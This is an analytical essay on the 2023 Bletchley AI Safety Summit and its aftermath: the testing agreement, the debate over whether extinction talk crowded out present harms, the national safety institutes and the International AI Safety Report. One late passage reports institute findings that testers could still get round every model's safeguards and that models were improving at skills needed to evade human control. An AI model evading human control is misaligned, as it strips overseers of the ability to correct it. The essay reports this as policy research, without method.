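Harris also announced a US AI Safety Institute, as did Raimondo at Bletchley. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) said the summit was there to address "the unique dangers of the most advanced AI" and that the institute would test for known and emerging risks at the frontier. It would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and form a partnership with its British counterpart. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) described a wider remit that also included guidance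 on watermarking, privacy and algorithmic discrimination.

The United States was therefore both cooperating and competing with the summit. Raimondo used the host's language at the summit, while Harris, speaking about an hour away, made what CSIS called a more diplomatic version of the critics' case. Keegan McBride, an Oxford lecturer, argued that the executive order and a new G7 code of conduct had undercut Britain's attempt to set the rules. He had a point, since the American order was binding on companies, unlike the non-binding Bletchley Declaration.

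### What the summit produced

The summit had four main outputs:

- the declaration, which New Zealand, also on the guest list, joined in October 2024
- an arrangement between some governments and AI companies on testing new models
- a "State of the Science" report under Yoshua Bengio, with advisers from the participating countries, which later became the *International AI Safety Report*
- a promise to meet again, first at a small virtual summit that South Korea would co-host within six months and then in France a year later

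Britain and its partners also announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa. Sunak had announced the British safety institute the week before the summit, so it was not strictly a result of it.

The testing arrangement came closest to a guardrail on companies. Ten countries and the EU took part, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Sunak called it a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the official statement of the session's outcome, records the participants' agreement that developers and governments share responsibility for safety and that models should be tested both before and after deployment. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in testing, and they "plan to" develop shared methods.

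But in the statement, no company explicitly promises to hand over a model. That promise appears only in the Chair's Summary, where the companies agree to "support" independent testing of the next versions of their models. Neither document sets a deadline or specifies what should happen if a test finds something dangerous. A company could take part in good faith, learn that its model helps people make pathogens, and release it anyway without breaking the agreement.

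According to the Chair's Summary, several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Some suggested that governments should, in certain circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe, which would create "gates" before deployment. Others wanted governments to test models during training. The participants left these proposals to later summits.

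### How campaigners would have scored it

Some campaigners had set out before the summit what would count as success. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), first released in October 2023, graded possible outcomes as "insufficient", "adequate" or "excellent". Andrea Miotti worked for Control AI, a campaign group, and for Conjecture, an AI company invited to the summit. The paper proposed that a single international body should do all the most advanced AI research and that everyone else should be banned from training a model with more than 10^24 computing operations. This limit is a hundredth of the threshold at which California's duties on frontier developers now apply.

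An "excellent" result required world leaders to agree on concrete limits to the scale of AI models and commit to ending the race to artificial general intelligence, and they did neither. The conditions for an "adequate" result were easier to meet.

| Condition for "adequate" | What happened at Bletchley | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| All attendees acknowledge that continued frontier development poses an extinction risk | They signed a warning of "catastrophic" harm; one roundtable could not rule out an existential threat | No |
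| They agree in principle that major governments must limit further scaling | One roundtable raised restrictions or a partial pause | No |
| They agree that developers must prove very advanced systems safe before building or deploying them | Some participants suggested this for deployment | No |
| They make an international regime for frontier AI a priority for later summits | They agreed to more summits, a science report and cooperation on testing | In part |

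Most of Miotti's description of the remaining grade, "insufficient", fits the summit: voluntary measures, no enforcement, companies largely governing themselves, and no limit on scaling. But Miotti also expected governments at an insufficient summit to "fail to agree on common principles", and they did agree on some, though vague ones.

The grade is fair on Miotti's scale, but the scale is severe. An "adequate" grade would have required the United States and China to endorse limits on their leading AI companies at a first meeting, because of a risk that experts disputed. Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor who does not consider himself a "doomer", argued that the alternative to Bletchley was "nothing at all" rather than a better event. That comparison is a better standard for judging the diplomacy, though Miotti's scale is more useful for judging how much protection the summit provided. By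 that measure, a person who believed that AI might cause extinction within five years was hardly any safer after the summit than before it.

### How far existential risk dominated

Critics and supporters of the summit often disagree about how much of it was about extinction, partly because they are looking at different things.

Loss of control had one of the eight roundtables, as did the effects of AI on society. However, all eight were about frontier AI, so delegates had no obvious place to discuss the simpler software that councils and employers already used. The Chair's Summary notes "a range of views" about which risks should come first, and states that work on frontier risks does not exclude work on existing ones.

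The speeches focused less on existential risk than the summit's reputation suggests. Sunak read out the extinction statement in October, but he used neither "extinction" nor "existential" in his closing speech. He mentioned "losing control of AI completely" once, at the end of a list that began with bias and misinformation. Raimondo used neither word. Harris said "existential" six times, five of them about harms that were already happening.

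Some outlets gave extinction much more prominence. GB News headlined its report on the October speech *Sunak issues terrifying AI warning over risk of 'EXTINCTION'* (Cooke, 2023), although Sunak had played the risk down. In the Spectator, Heale's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023) suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname. LBC's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle 'full spectrum'* (2023) instead led with Harris's argument that concern had to go beyond existential fears.

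A few headlines cannot show what the coverage as a whole was like, and none of the available counts cover the summit alone. A researcher at the University of Nottingham searched a news database for existential risk and AI in June 2023 and found over 2,000 articles, so the press was covering the subject well before Bletchley. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of AI articles containing language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT's release. That measure includes words such as "risk", "harm" and "safe", so it could count stories about biased software as well as stories about extinction. The study also found that writers increasingly referred to "AI risks" without explaining what the risks were.

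Sunak also ended the summit by interviewing Elon Musk, a signatory of the pause letter. CSIS considered this a fitting conclusion because it again put long-term risks first. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, called the interview "not only bizarre" but a mistake, since technology executives have a financial interest in how governments regulate them.

Existential risk was least prominent in the signed declaration, where it appears only as one possible reading of "catastrophic". This helps to explain why Oxford's experts disagreed so sharply that week. Tasioulas was describing the declaration, signed by 28 countries, when he said it defined safety so broadly that it included almost everything. Brent Mittelstadt thought the organisers had defined safety "narrowly around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity, and terrorism", but he was describing the meeting Britain had planned.

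## Did talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Two days before the Bletchley summit opened, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's union federation, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, among the signatories.

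The signatories called the summit a closed-door event, "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks from systems made by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. They wrote that employers were already firing people by algorithm and that lenders were unfairly profiling applicants by identity or postcode. They objected to both the summit's subject and its guest list. Much of the later debate treated these as a single complaint, though resolving one might not resolve the other.

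The worry that talk of extinction crowds out present harms is older than the summit. In 2022 interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, some AI experts feared that stories about superintelligence would distract people from more pressing issues. One remarked that such stories are easy to tell, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

### The argument in steps

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call the complaint about the subject the "Distraction Argument". A full version has four steps:

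1. Ministers, journalists, funders and the public can attend to only so many problems.
2. In 2023, extinction took a large share of the attention that they gave to AI.
3. As a result, they did less about the harms that AI was already causing.
4. AI companies benefited, because distant risks cost them little now, and so they had a reason to keep the talk going.

The damage would be the same if no company gained from the talk of extinction. The claim that companies do gain offers a reason the talk might persist, and it is also the part of the argument that makes people angriest.

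Critics gave different reasons why talk of extinction might crowd out present harms. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay from the summer of 2023, a group of researchers warned that fear of a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. They reasoned that institutions have limited attention and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, argued in Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* that work on rules against theoretical risks takes up lawmakers' time and effort that could go into laws against present dangers.

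Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told the magazine that she accepted the points about distraction and "corporate co-option", but had begun to worry that any focus on risks was "overly helpful to corporations at the expense of people". Her worry came from seeing how willingly companies signed up to a risk-based approach at Bletchley and at similar events that week. She wanted lawmakers to start from people's rights and ask how to protect them. On that view, Kamala Harris's "full spectrum" of risks would still have been the wrong starting point, even though it added bias and deepfakes.

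Three weeks after the summit, *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (King's College London, 2023) gathered several more versions of this criticism. Peta Masters suspected leading developers of overstating what their products could do and hyping the dangers to stay "in the driver's seat". Juan Grigera repeated the open letter's point that workers and communities had been excluded.

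Mercedes Bunz criticised the government instead. Sunak had said that it was hard to regulate AI without fully understanding it, yet public bodies were already using AI on citizens in policing, welfare and migration. Bunz recalled the algorithm with which Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had further marked down disadvantaged students. Their colleague Raquel Iniesta was more positive than the others and thought that Bletchley had exceeded expectations for a first summit.

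The claim about how much attention extinction received is the easiest of the four steps to judge. It is roughly true of the summit's agenda and many headlines, but false of the declaration. The other three steps need more evidence.

### What happened when people read about extinction

If attention is limited, people who hear more about extinction should worry less about bias and job losses. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology and registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

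One group of participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated both kinds of risk. In the first study they rated how capable AI was of causing each kind. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed likelihood with impact, so in the second study they asked separately how likely an outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third they asked all three questions. The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines, in points on the scale, with p-values adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually want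 a p-value below 0.05 before they rule out chance.

| What participants rated | Study 1 (US) | Study 2 (US and UK) | Study 3 (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 (p < 0.01) | – | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 (p = 0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | – | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (p = 0.56) |
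| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The headlines raised fears of catastrophe but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they raised it slightly. Participants in the third study thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, but they rated the two about equal in impact.

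Only one result clearly favours the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study found no such drop, but all its participants were American. Only the second study included British participants, so it is still unclear whether the drop would recur in Britain, which hosted the summit.

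Five headlines are also a weak treatment, since the control group had probably already seen the extinction warning in 2023. More importantly, people can give everything a high score on a rating scale, while an official with eight roundtables to fill has to choose which topics to include.

The findings therefore bear on what individuals worry about, and offer little evidence about invitations, budgets or bills. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, still treat the distraction question as contested, because the experiments leave open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. The signatories of the open letter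 would agree, since they wrote to Sunak about his summit and were not mainly concerned with the public's capacity for worry.

### Agendas, grants and laws

*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) is by Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body. They argue that the UK summit and the G7's Hiroshima process gave priority to speculative catastrophes and a narrow, technical idea of safety, which left a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers had already documented.

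A review of 167 papers aimed to show what had been overlooked. The papers were found by following citations from a core set and searching five databases. The review sorted their contents into 14 kinds of risk and harm, affecting individuals, society or the natural world. The papers covered discriminatory output, breaches of privacy, and the exploitation of workers and natural resources on which large models depend.

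The review is good evidence that researchers knew a great deal about these harms by the time of the summit, although Domínguez Hernández and colleagues acknowledge that it is not systematic, and many of the papers were preprints. It is weaker evidence about governments, because it covers academic papers and not summit programmes or budgets. In one respect, the number of papers even counts against the distraction argument, since many researchers were evidently still studying bias.

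But their mention of the G7 is awkward for the British government, because officials had left bias and misinformation to other forums, including the G7's Hiroshima process. If the G7 overlooked the same harms, this division of labour left some of them unaddressed.

An early attempt to look for displacement directly appeared on an online forum in late 2023. Its writer worked in AI governance and admitted to being closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. The analysis compared the months before and after the warnings of spring 2023, and found little sign that concern about present harms had suffered:

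- Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose, although a rough statistical model suggested that interest in existential risk might have reduced interest in copyright.
- Prominent critics of AI companies gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before.
- The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021.
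- President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job displacement alongside dangerous models.

The writer counted the Bletchley summit as weak evidence that talk of extinction did crowd out present harms, since three of its four roundtables on risks covered topics related to extinction.

Harris announced during the summit that ten philanthropies had committed an initial $200 million to causes such as workers' rights and preventing discrimination, another sign that there was still money for work on present harms. The argument about extinction may even have helped to raise it.

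This evidence is useful as little more than a record of 2023. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so a change of priorities in the spring might not show in their grants by the winter. Interest in AI in general was growing after ChatGPT, and searches for bias might have grown even faster without the extinction warnings. Most of the evidence was also American. The writer conceded that each line of evidence was weak on its own.

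Swoboda and colleagues nonetheless rely on it heavily in concluding that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. They are not neutral either, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. They do add a good example from 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models but signed several others on deepfakes and fake content.

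Counts of research papers through 2025 show a similar pattern. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for safety topics. Papers on safety rose from about 600 in 2022 to over 2,000 in 2025. False information and discrimination were the most common topics throughout, well ahead of malicious use. The big developers' technical documents also mentioned discrimination and hate speech from the start, although this doesn't prove that anyone fixed these problems.

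Chalkidis and Søgaard did not count papers on loss of control, so they cannot say how the share of such papers changed. But their figures give little reason to think that worry about extinction had driven the study of bias out of AI research. They found that researchers neglected some present harms almost completely. Of 18,000 papers in 2025, ten dealt with effects on users' thinking or mental health, and none dealt with the loss of skills among people who rely on AI. The explanations they suggest include the demands of regulators, commercial incentives and the ease of measuring some harms, but not talk of extinction.

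Britain is the hardest case for both sides because the extinction warning had the most influence there and the government did the least about present harms. Its fairness principles still had no statutory force after the summit. But if fear of extinction had pushed those harms aside, one would expect Britain to have passed a law on frontier AI instead of one on biased software. Sunak's government passed neither, and its reluctance to legislate predated the warnings.

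In Britain, the things that talk of extinction displaced were probably smaller and harder to measure. The topic took up the prime minister's time and changed the taskforce's purpose. It may also have let the government avoid an embarrassing subject. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group complained that public bodies were exposing citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale" with systems already in use. A summit on automated decisions in welfare would have drawn such criticism to the government hosting it.

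Critics found some support in Parliament. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords later called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, but accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

### Who profits from the talk

On the summit's first day, two of the industry's best-known scientists, Yann LeCun of Meta and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, were arguing about the motives behind warnings of existential risk. LeCun had accused rivals, including Hassabis, of playing up the risk to achieve "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own interests. Hassabis called such criticism preposterous, according to Bloomberg's *AI doomers take center stage at the UK's AI Summit*.

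*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists several ways talk of extinction could benefit AI companies. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which helps with publicity, recruitment and investment. Executives gain standing as the people who understand the danger. New rules might impose compliance costs that smaller competitors cannot afford. A company can also appear to welcome regulation while steering it away from ordinary products and from awkward issues such as copyright.

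The last two stories don't fit together well. Red tape heavy enough to keep out small competitors would also burden the large companies. If the talk leads to no rules, it places little burden on them but keeps nobody out. The second story fits Britain in 2023 much better, because the companies came away with prestige and a testing arrangement that had no deadlines or penalties. It also fits the claim that distant risks place little burden on them now.

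Swoboda and colleagues reply that powerful industries usually play down risks, as tobacco and energy companies did, and that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation. They have a point about the long run, but a risky strategy can still work for a year or two. Executives may also have had no such strategy, and benefited from the extinction statement while fully believing it.

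Matt Clifford, who helped to organise the summit as Sunak's representative, disputed that the risks were distant. He told reporters that the summit was about "next year's models". If so, developers' obligations should have started with those models too, but developers were free to ignore the commitments they accepted.

Companies could also profit from the opposite view. Meta, LeCun's employer, gave away its Llama models and stood to lose from any restriction on open release. CSIS thought that the summit's scepticism about such models was aimed almost entirely at Llama 2. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, went to Bletchley hoping that "doomer" talk would not dominate, and promised to push for attention to practical, near-term harms. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, also wanted the focus on current problems. Anyone who dismisses Hassabis's warning because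 of who pays him has to dismiss these versions of the distraction argument as well. That objection does not apply to the unions and rights groups, which had no models to sell.

Perhaps the strongest form of the corporate argument doesn't depend on motives. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, told government leaders and company executives on the summit's second day that a handful of firms risked entrenching their dominance over the economy and society. She attributed this to their accumulation of data, computing power, talent and capital (*Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak, 2023). Such dominance would be a problem whether or not AI can cause extinction.

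More recent critics have again focused on motives and ideology. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the existential risk narrative as functioning "less as science than as ideology" and distracting from surveillance and concentrated power. But an idea can serve somebody's interests and still be true, so this criticism does not show how large the risk is.

### "Why not both?"

In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, responded in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) by asking why anyone should have to choose between addressing present harms and existential risk. He argues that good regulation has to deal with both, and that decisions about AI now may limit the options later. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022)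 argues that existing and near-term systems could themselves raise existential risks from other sources.

Price's main argument is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real figure nearer 1 in 100.

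For AI that could threaten humanity, Price suggests a crude upper limit on acceptable risk of about one in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. The burden of proof therefore falls mostly on people who dismiss the danger, who need to be almost certain they are right, while those who raise the alarm need only show that the danger is not negligible.

A well-known problem with this is that if tiny probabilities count, a sufficiently horrible story could stop any project. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Price grants the point but replies that the claimed probabilities of AI disasters are far from tiny.

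Later estimates support that reply, at least for catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who on average gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 from AI with capabilities that could cause mass harm. They gave a 12.8% chance of catastrophic harm from false or misleading information, which most critics of Bletchley would call a present harm. These are informed guesses, but they suggest that present harms are not necessarily small.

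Price seems right against critics who think extinction is too speculative to discuss, but his principle is much less help in deciding how much of a summit the subject deserves. Taken literally, his upper limit of a one in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 800 expected deaths. That is plenty to justify a research programme, but hardly enough to justify devoting a government's only AI summit to extinction. Most people who fear extinction put the chance far higher, and Bostrom would add the loss of all future generations. But then the case for giving extinction priority rests on those estimates and values, which the two sides dispute.

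The 2023 forum writer reached a similar conclusion, and thought that agreement about the size of the risks would end the argument about distraction. Such agreement might settle the dispute over the summit's subject, but it would not have got the TUC invited.

### Seats

Hoes and Gilardi found that people can be concerned about both kinds of risk at once, but places at a 150-person meeting are limited. Invitations are therefore the clearest case in which one group's gain is another's loss. Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, complained that AI was already affecting who gets hired and fired, while working people had "yet to be given a seat at the table". Her complaint was about who took part, so it isn't answered by saying that people can care about both kinds of risk.

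Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the boundaries of a field determine whom others regard as its experts, and so who joins political discussions about it. If "AI safety" means preventing future catastrophes, a researcher who has spent ten years on biased software is not a safety expert, even if her work has prevented many harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count any research that aims to reduce harm from AI as safety research, and want researchers on both present harms and future catastrophes in those discussions.

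Some absences mattered more than the overall numbers. Chinasa Okolo of Brookings, who attended, told Scientific American that the main discussions left out the harm AI does to data labellers, who prepare material for training models. Steven Jiawei Hai at King's thought too few developing countries took part. Experts on frontier models could have put these people's problems on the agenda, but they had less reason to than those affected, and would have known less about the problems.

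The open letter overstated the exclusion a little. The guest list included several of the summit's critics, and Kak spoke to the most important attendees on the second day. On the first day, a dozen of the civil society participants said in their own statement, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), that governments had invited "only a small subset" of the groups working on AI. One of the signatories, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, works on extreme risks, so the two sides were not as clearly divided as the press suggested.

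They asked governments to enforce existing laws and to pass new ones that would require independent testing, establish legal liability and let regulators impose sanctions. They argued that this was "critical groundwork" for dealing with later risks. The argument is strongest for testing, since a regulator that has learned to demand evidence from the makers of hiring software could also demand it from a frontier developer. It is weaker for liability, because the courts that can compensate a rejected job applicant would not exist after an extinction.

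Apart from the pause itself, though, the list looks much like the demands in the pause letter. The two groups were competing for Sunak's attention while asking him for many of the same laws. Max Tegmark, who had called for the pause, told Bloomberg at the end of the first day that people worried about loss of control now realised they needed those warning about immediate harms as allies to get any safety standards in place.

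## Safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report

Neither side in that dispute got the laws it wanted in 2023. But around the time of the summit, the British government started a public institute to test frontier models, which other governments soon copied, and a scientific report on AI risk led by Yoshua Bengio. Both lasted, and both filled a gap, because ministers had been relying on experts who disagreed with one another and on companies that were selling models, and had few staff who could check either group's claims.

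### Britain's institute

In November 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), its third name in seven months. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) puts AISI's funding at £100 million until 2030. AISI describes itself as a directorate of the science and technology department, so ministers could probably close it without asking Parliament.

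According to AISI's progress reports, between October 2023 and February 2024 it hired 23 researchers, recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, and began testing models before their release. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco. That month it published its first results, which covered what leading models could do in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, how well they performed as agents, and how well their safeguards worked.

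The institute can test models because companies agree to it. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. The British government has since signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that all include commitments to work with the institute, as AISI noted in its review of 2025. A research partnership with Google DeepMind includes shared access to data, and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to collaborate on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

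Memoranda of this kind are not normally legally binding. Araujo and colleagues list the lack of regulatory powers among the defining features of the early institutes. The British institute cannot order a company to hand over a model, and it cannot block a release if a test goes badly. This weakness may have helped it at first, since a company will probably show more to a tester that cannot punish it. But the institute also has a reason to be tactful, because a company that dislikes its findings could stop cooperating. Araujo and colleagues report a concern that the institutes' closeness to industry, however productive, might affect their impartiality.

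Still, the government now knows far more than it did at Bletchley. Its 2023 discussion paper left open whether models helped with biological weapons any more than a web search did. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models and concluded that the models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology, according to the regulatory news service MLex. Testers could still get round the safeguards of every model, though it took them 40 times longer than two years earlier. The institute also found that models were getting better at the skills needed to evade human control. Rishi Sunak had asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. That was a fair question in 2023, but it is a much weaker reason to delay legislation now that the institute has done this work.

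### The American institute and the network

The American institute, which Kamala Harris and Gina Raimondo had announced during the Bletchley summit, was far smaller, with $10 million and about a dozen staff almost a year later. Japan set up its own institute in February 2024, and Araujo and colleagues treat these three as a "first wave" with a common design. Each is a technical body inside government that deals only with the safety of advanced AI. They mainly run safety evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves in areas such as cyberattacks. They also do research, develop standards and cooperate with other governments.

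The EU's AI Office, which opened in early 2024, also tests models, but unlike the safety institutes, it is a regulator for the whole European AI market.

Some analysts complained that the institutes were too specialised and might neglect fairness and bias, much as unions and rights groups had complained about the summit. Araujo and colleagues answer that sector agencies are better placed to handle AI's effects in their own fields, while frontier models change so fast that they need a dedicated body. The British government had earlier divided the work in the same way, and the arrangement succeeds only if the sector agencies do their share of the work.

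Governments agreed to link the institutes in a statement of intent at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, according to the Australian government. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes followed in November, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. All of them had signed the Bletchley Declaration. China had too, but it is not a member, so the network lacks the participant that had made the summit unusual. (Araujo and colleagues mention a Chinese AI Safety Network but found that it had little government involvement.)

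The network is a forum for comparing methods. In July 2025 members published a joint exercise that tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. By early 2026 they had agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, although AISI acknowledged that how best to do this was still an open question.

According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network finished its first joint guidance in July 2026. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper logs. Shared methods are useful because two governments that test the same model differently may reach different conclusions about how dangerous it is. But the guidance covers only measurement, so each government still has to decide which results are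 too dangerous and how to respond.

### How experts write the report

The *International AI Safety Report* began as the "State of the Science" report that governments at Bletchley agreed to support. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024 for the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 before Paris, and the second in February 2026 before New Delhi. The British institute and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

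More than 30 people wrote the chapters of the second edition, and outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to three groups: a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers adopted the comments they thought appropriate. Bengio and colleagues stress that the panel gave only technical feedback and that the writers had full discretion over the text.

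Sunak had proposed a body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line. No government has such a veto over Bengio's report, which helps the writers to be frank but also means that no government is committed to the findings. A country that backs the report only nominates an expert and lends its name. The report makes no policy recommendations.

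The senior advisers for both editions included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who had signed the public warnings of 2023, and Arvind Narayanan, a critic of AI hype. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed both editions, as did the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation. No trade union reviewed either edition.

Both editions treat loss of control as a kind of malfunction, and the first places it next to sections on unreliable systems and bias. The topic takes up about ten of the roughly 95 pages on risks in the first edition and eight of about 52 in the second, a rise from roughly a tenth to nearly a sixth. The second edition concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control.

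*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) says that its 96 contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", about capabilities, risks and remedies. The second edition used work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to offer more specific scenarios. It says that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically.

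The International AI Safety Report also describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. This describes the problem better than calling the risks "speculative", because it treats waiting as a choice with its own dangers. However, it also gives ministers who prefer to wait a respectable reason to do so.

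An annual report also goes out of date quickly. Work on the first edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had thought out of reach until recently. He added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

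### Who backed each edition

Thirty countries nominated experts for the first full edition, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD. China nominated Yi Zeng, who had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, and the United States nominated someone from the Commerce Department. For the second edition, the number of countries fell to 29, according to Bengio and colleagues. The two lists of countries are identical except that the United States is missing from the second.

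That is a serious loss for a report about frontier AI, because most of the leading developers are American. But it did not lead other governments to leave. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, contributed a foreword that called safety and security "critical priorities", although the declaration from India's own summit later that month left out the word "safety".

Bengio and colleagues also limited the second edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the first edition had covered. They said this was partly because frontier risks are highly uncertain, which makes careful analysis more valuable, and partly because a new UN scientific panel could deal with broader concerns. The panel delivered a first report in time for a meeting of UN members in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer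 of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

The report therefore moved closer to the Bletchley agenda while the summits were moving away from it. Critics of Bletchley have some reason to object, since the report has the support of 29 governments and no longer has a section on bias. But the case for leaving subjects like bias to another forum is stronger than in 2023, because the UN panel is open to countries that the earlier forums left out.

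### What changed with the names

The British and American institutes and the international network have dropped the word "safety" from their names, but the institutes in Australia, Canada and Singapore still use it.

| Body | New name | Mandate | Money | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Still to test advanced AI and research its risks | Much larger | More on loss of control than before |
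| US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (2026) | Rewritten around industry, national security and competition | Still $10 million a year | Testing goes on, but the centre stopped publishing results |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) | Focused on the science of measurement | – | Joint tests, then shared guidance |

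The British change took effect on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, according to a note that AISI (2024) later added to an older page. The government announced it under the title "Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth", which suggested that ministers had lost interest in the more extreme dangers.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats the renaming of the British and American institutes, and the summits' move from "Safety" to "Impact", as a retreat from checking for catastrophic risks.

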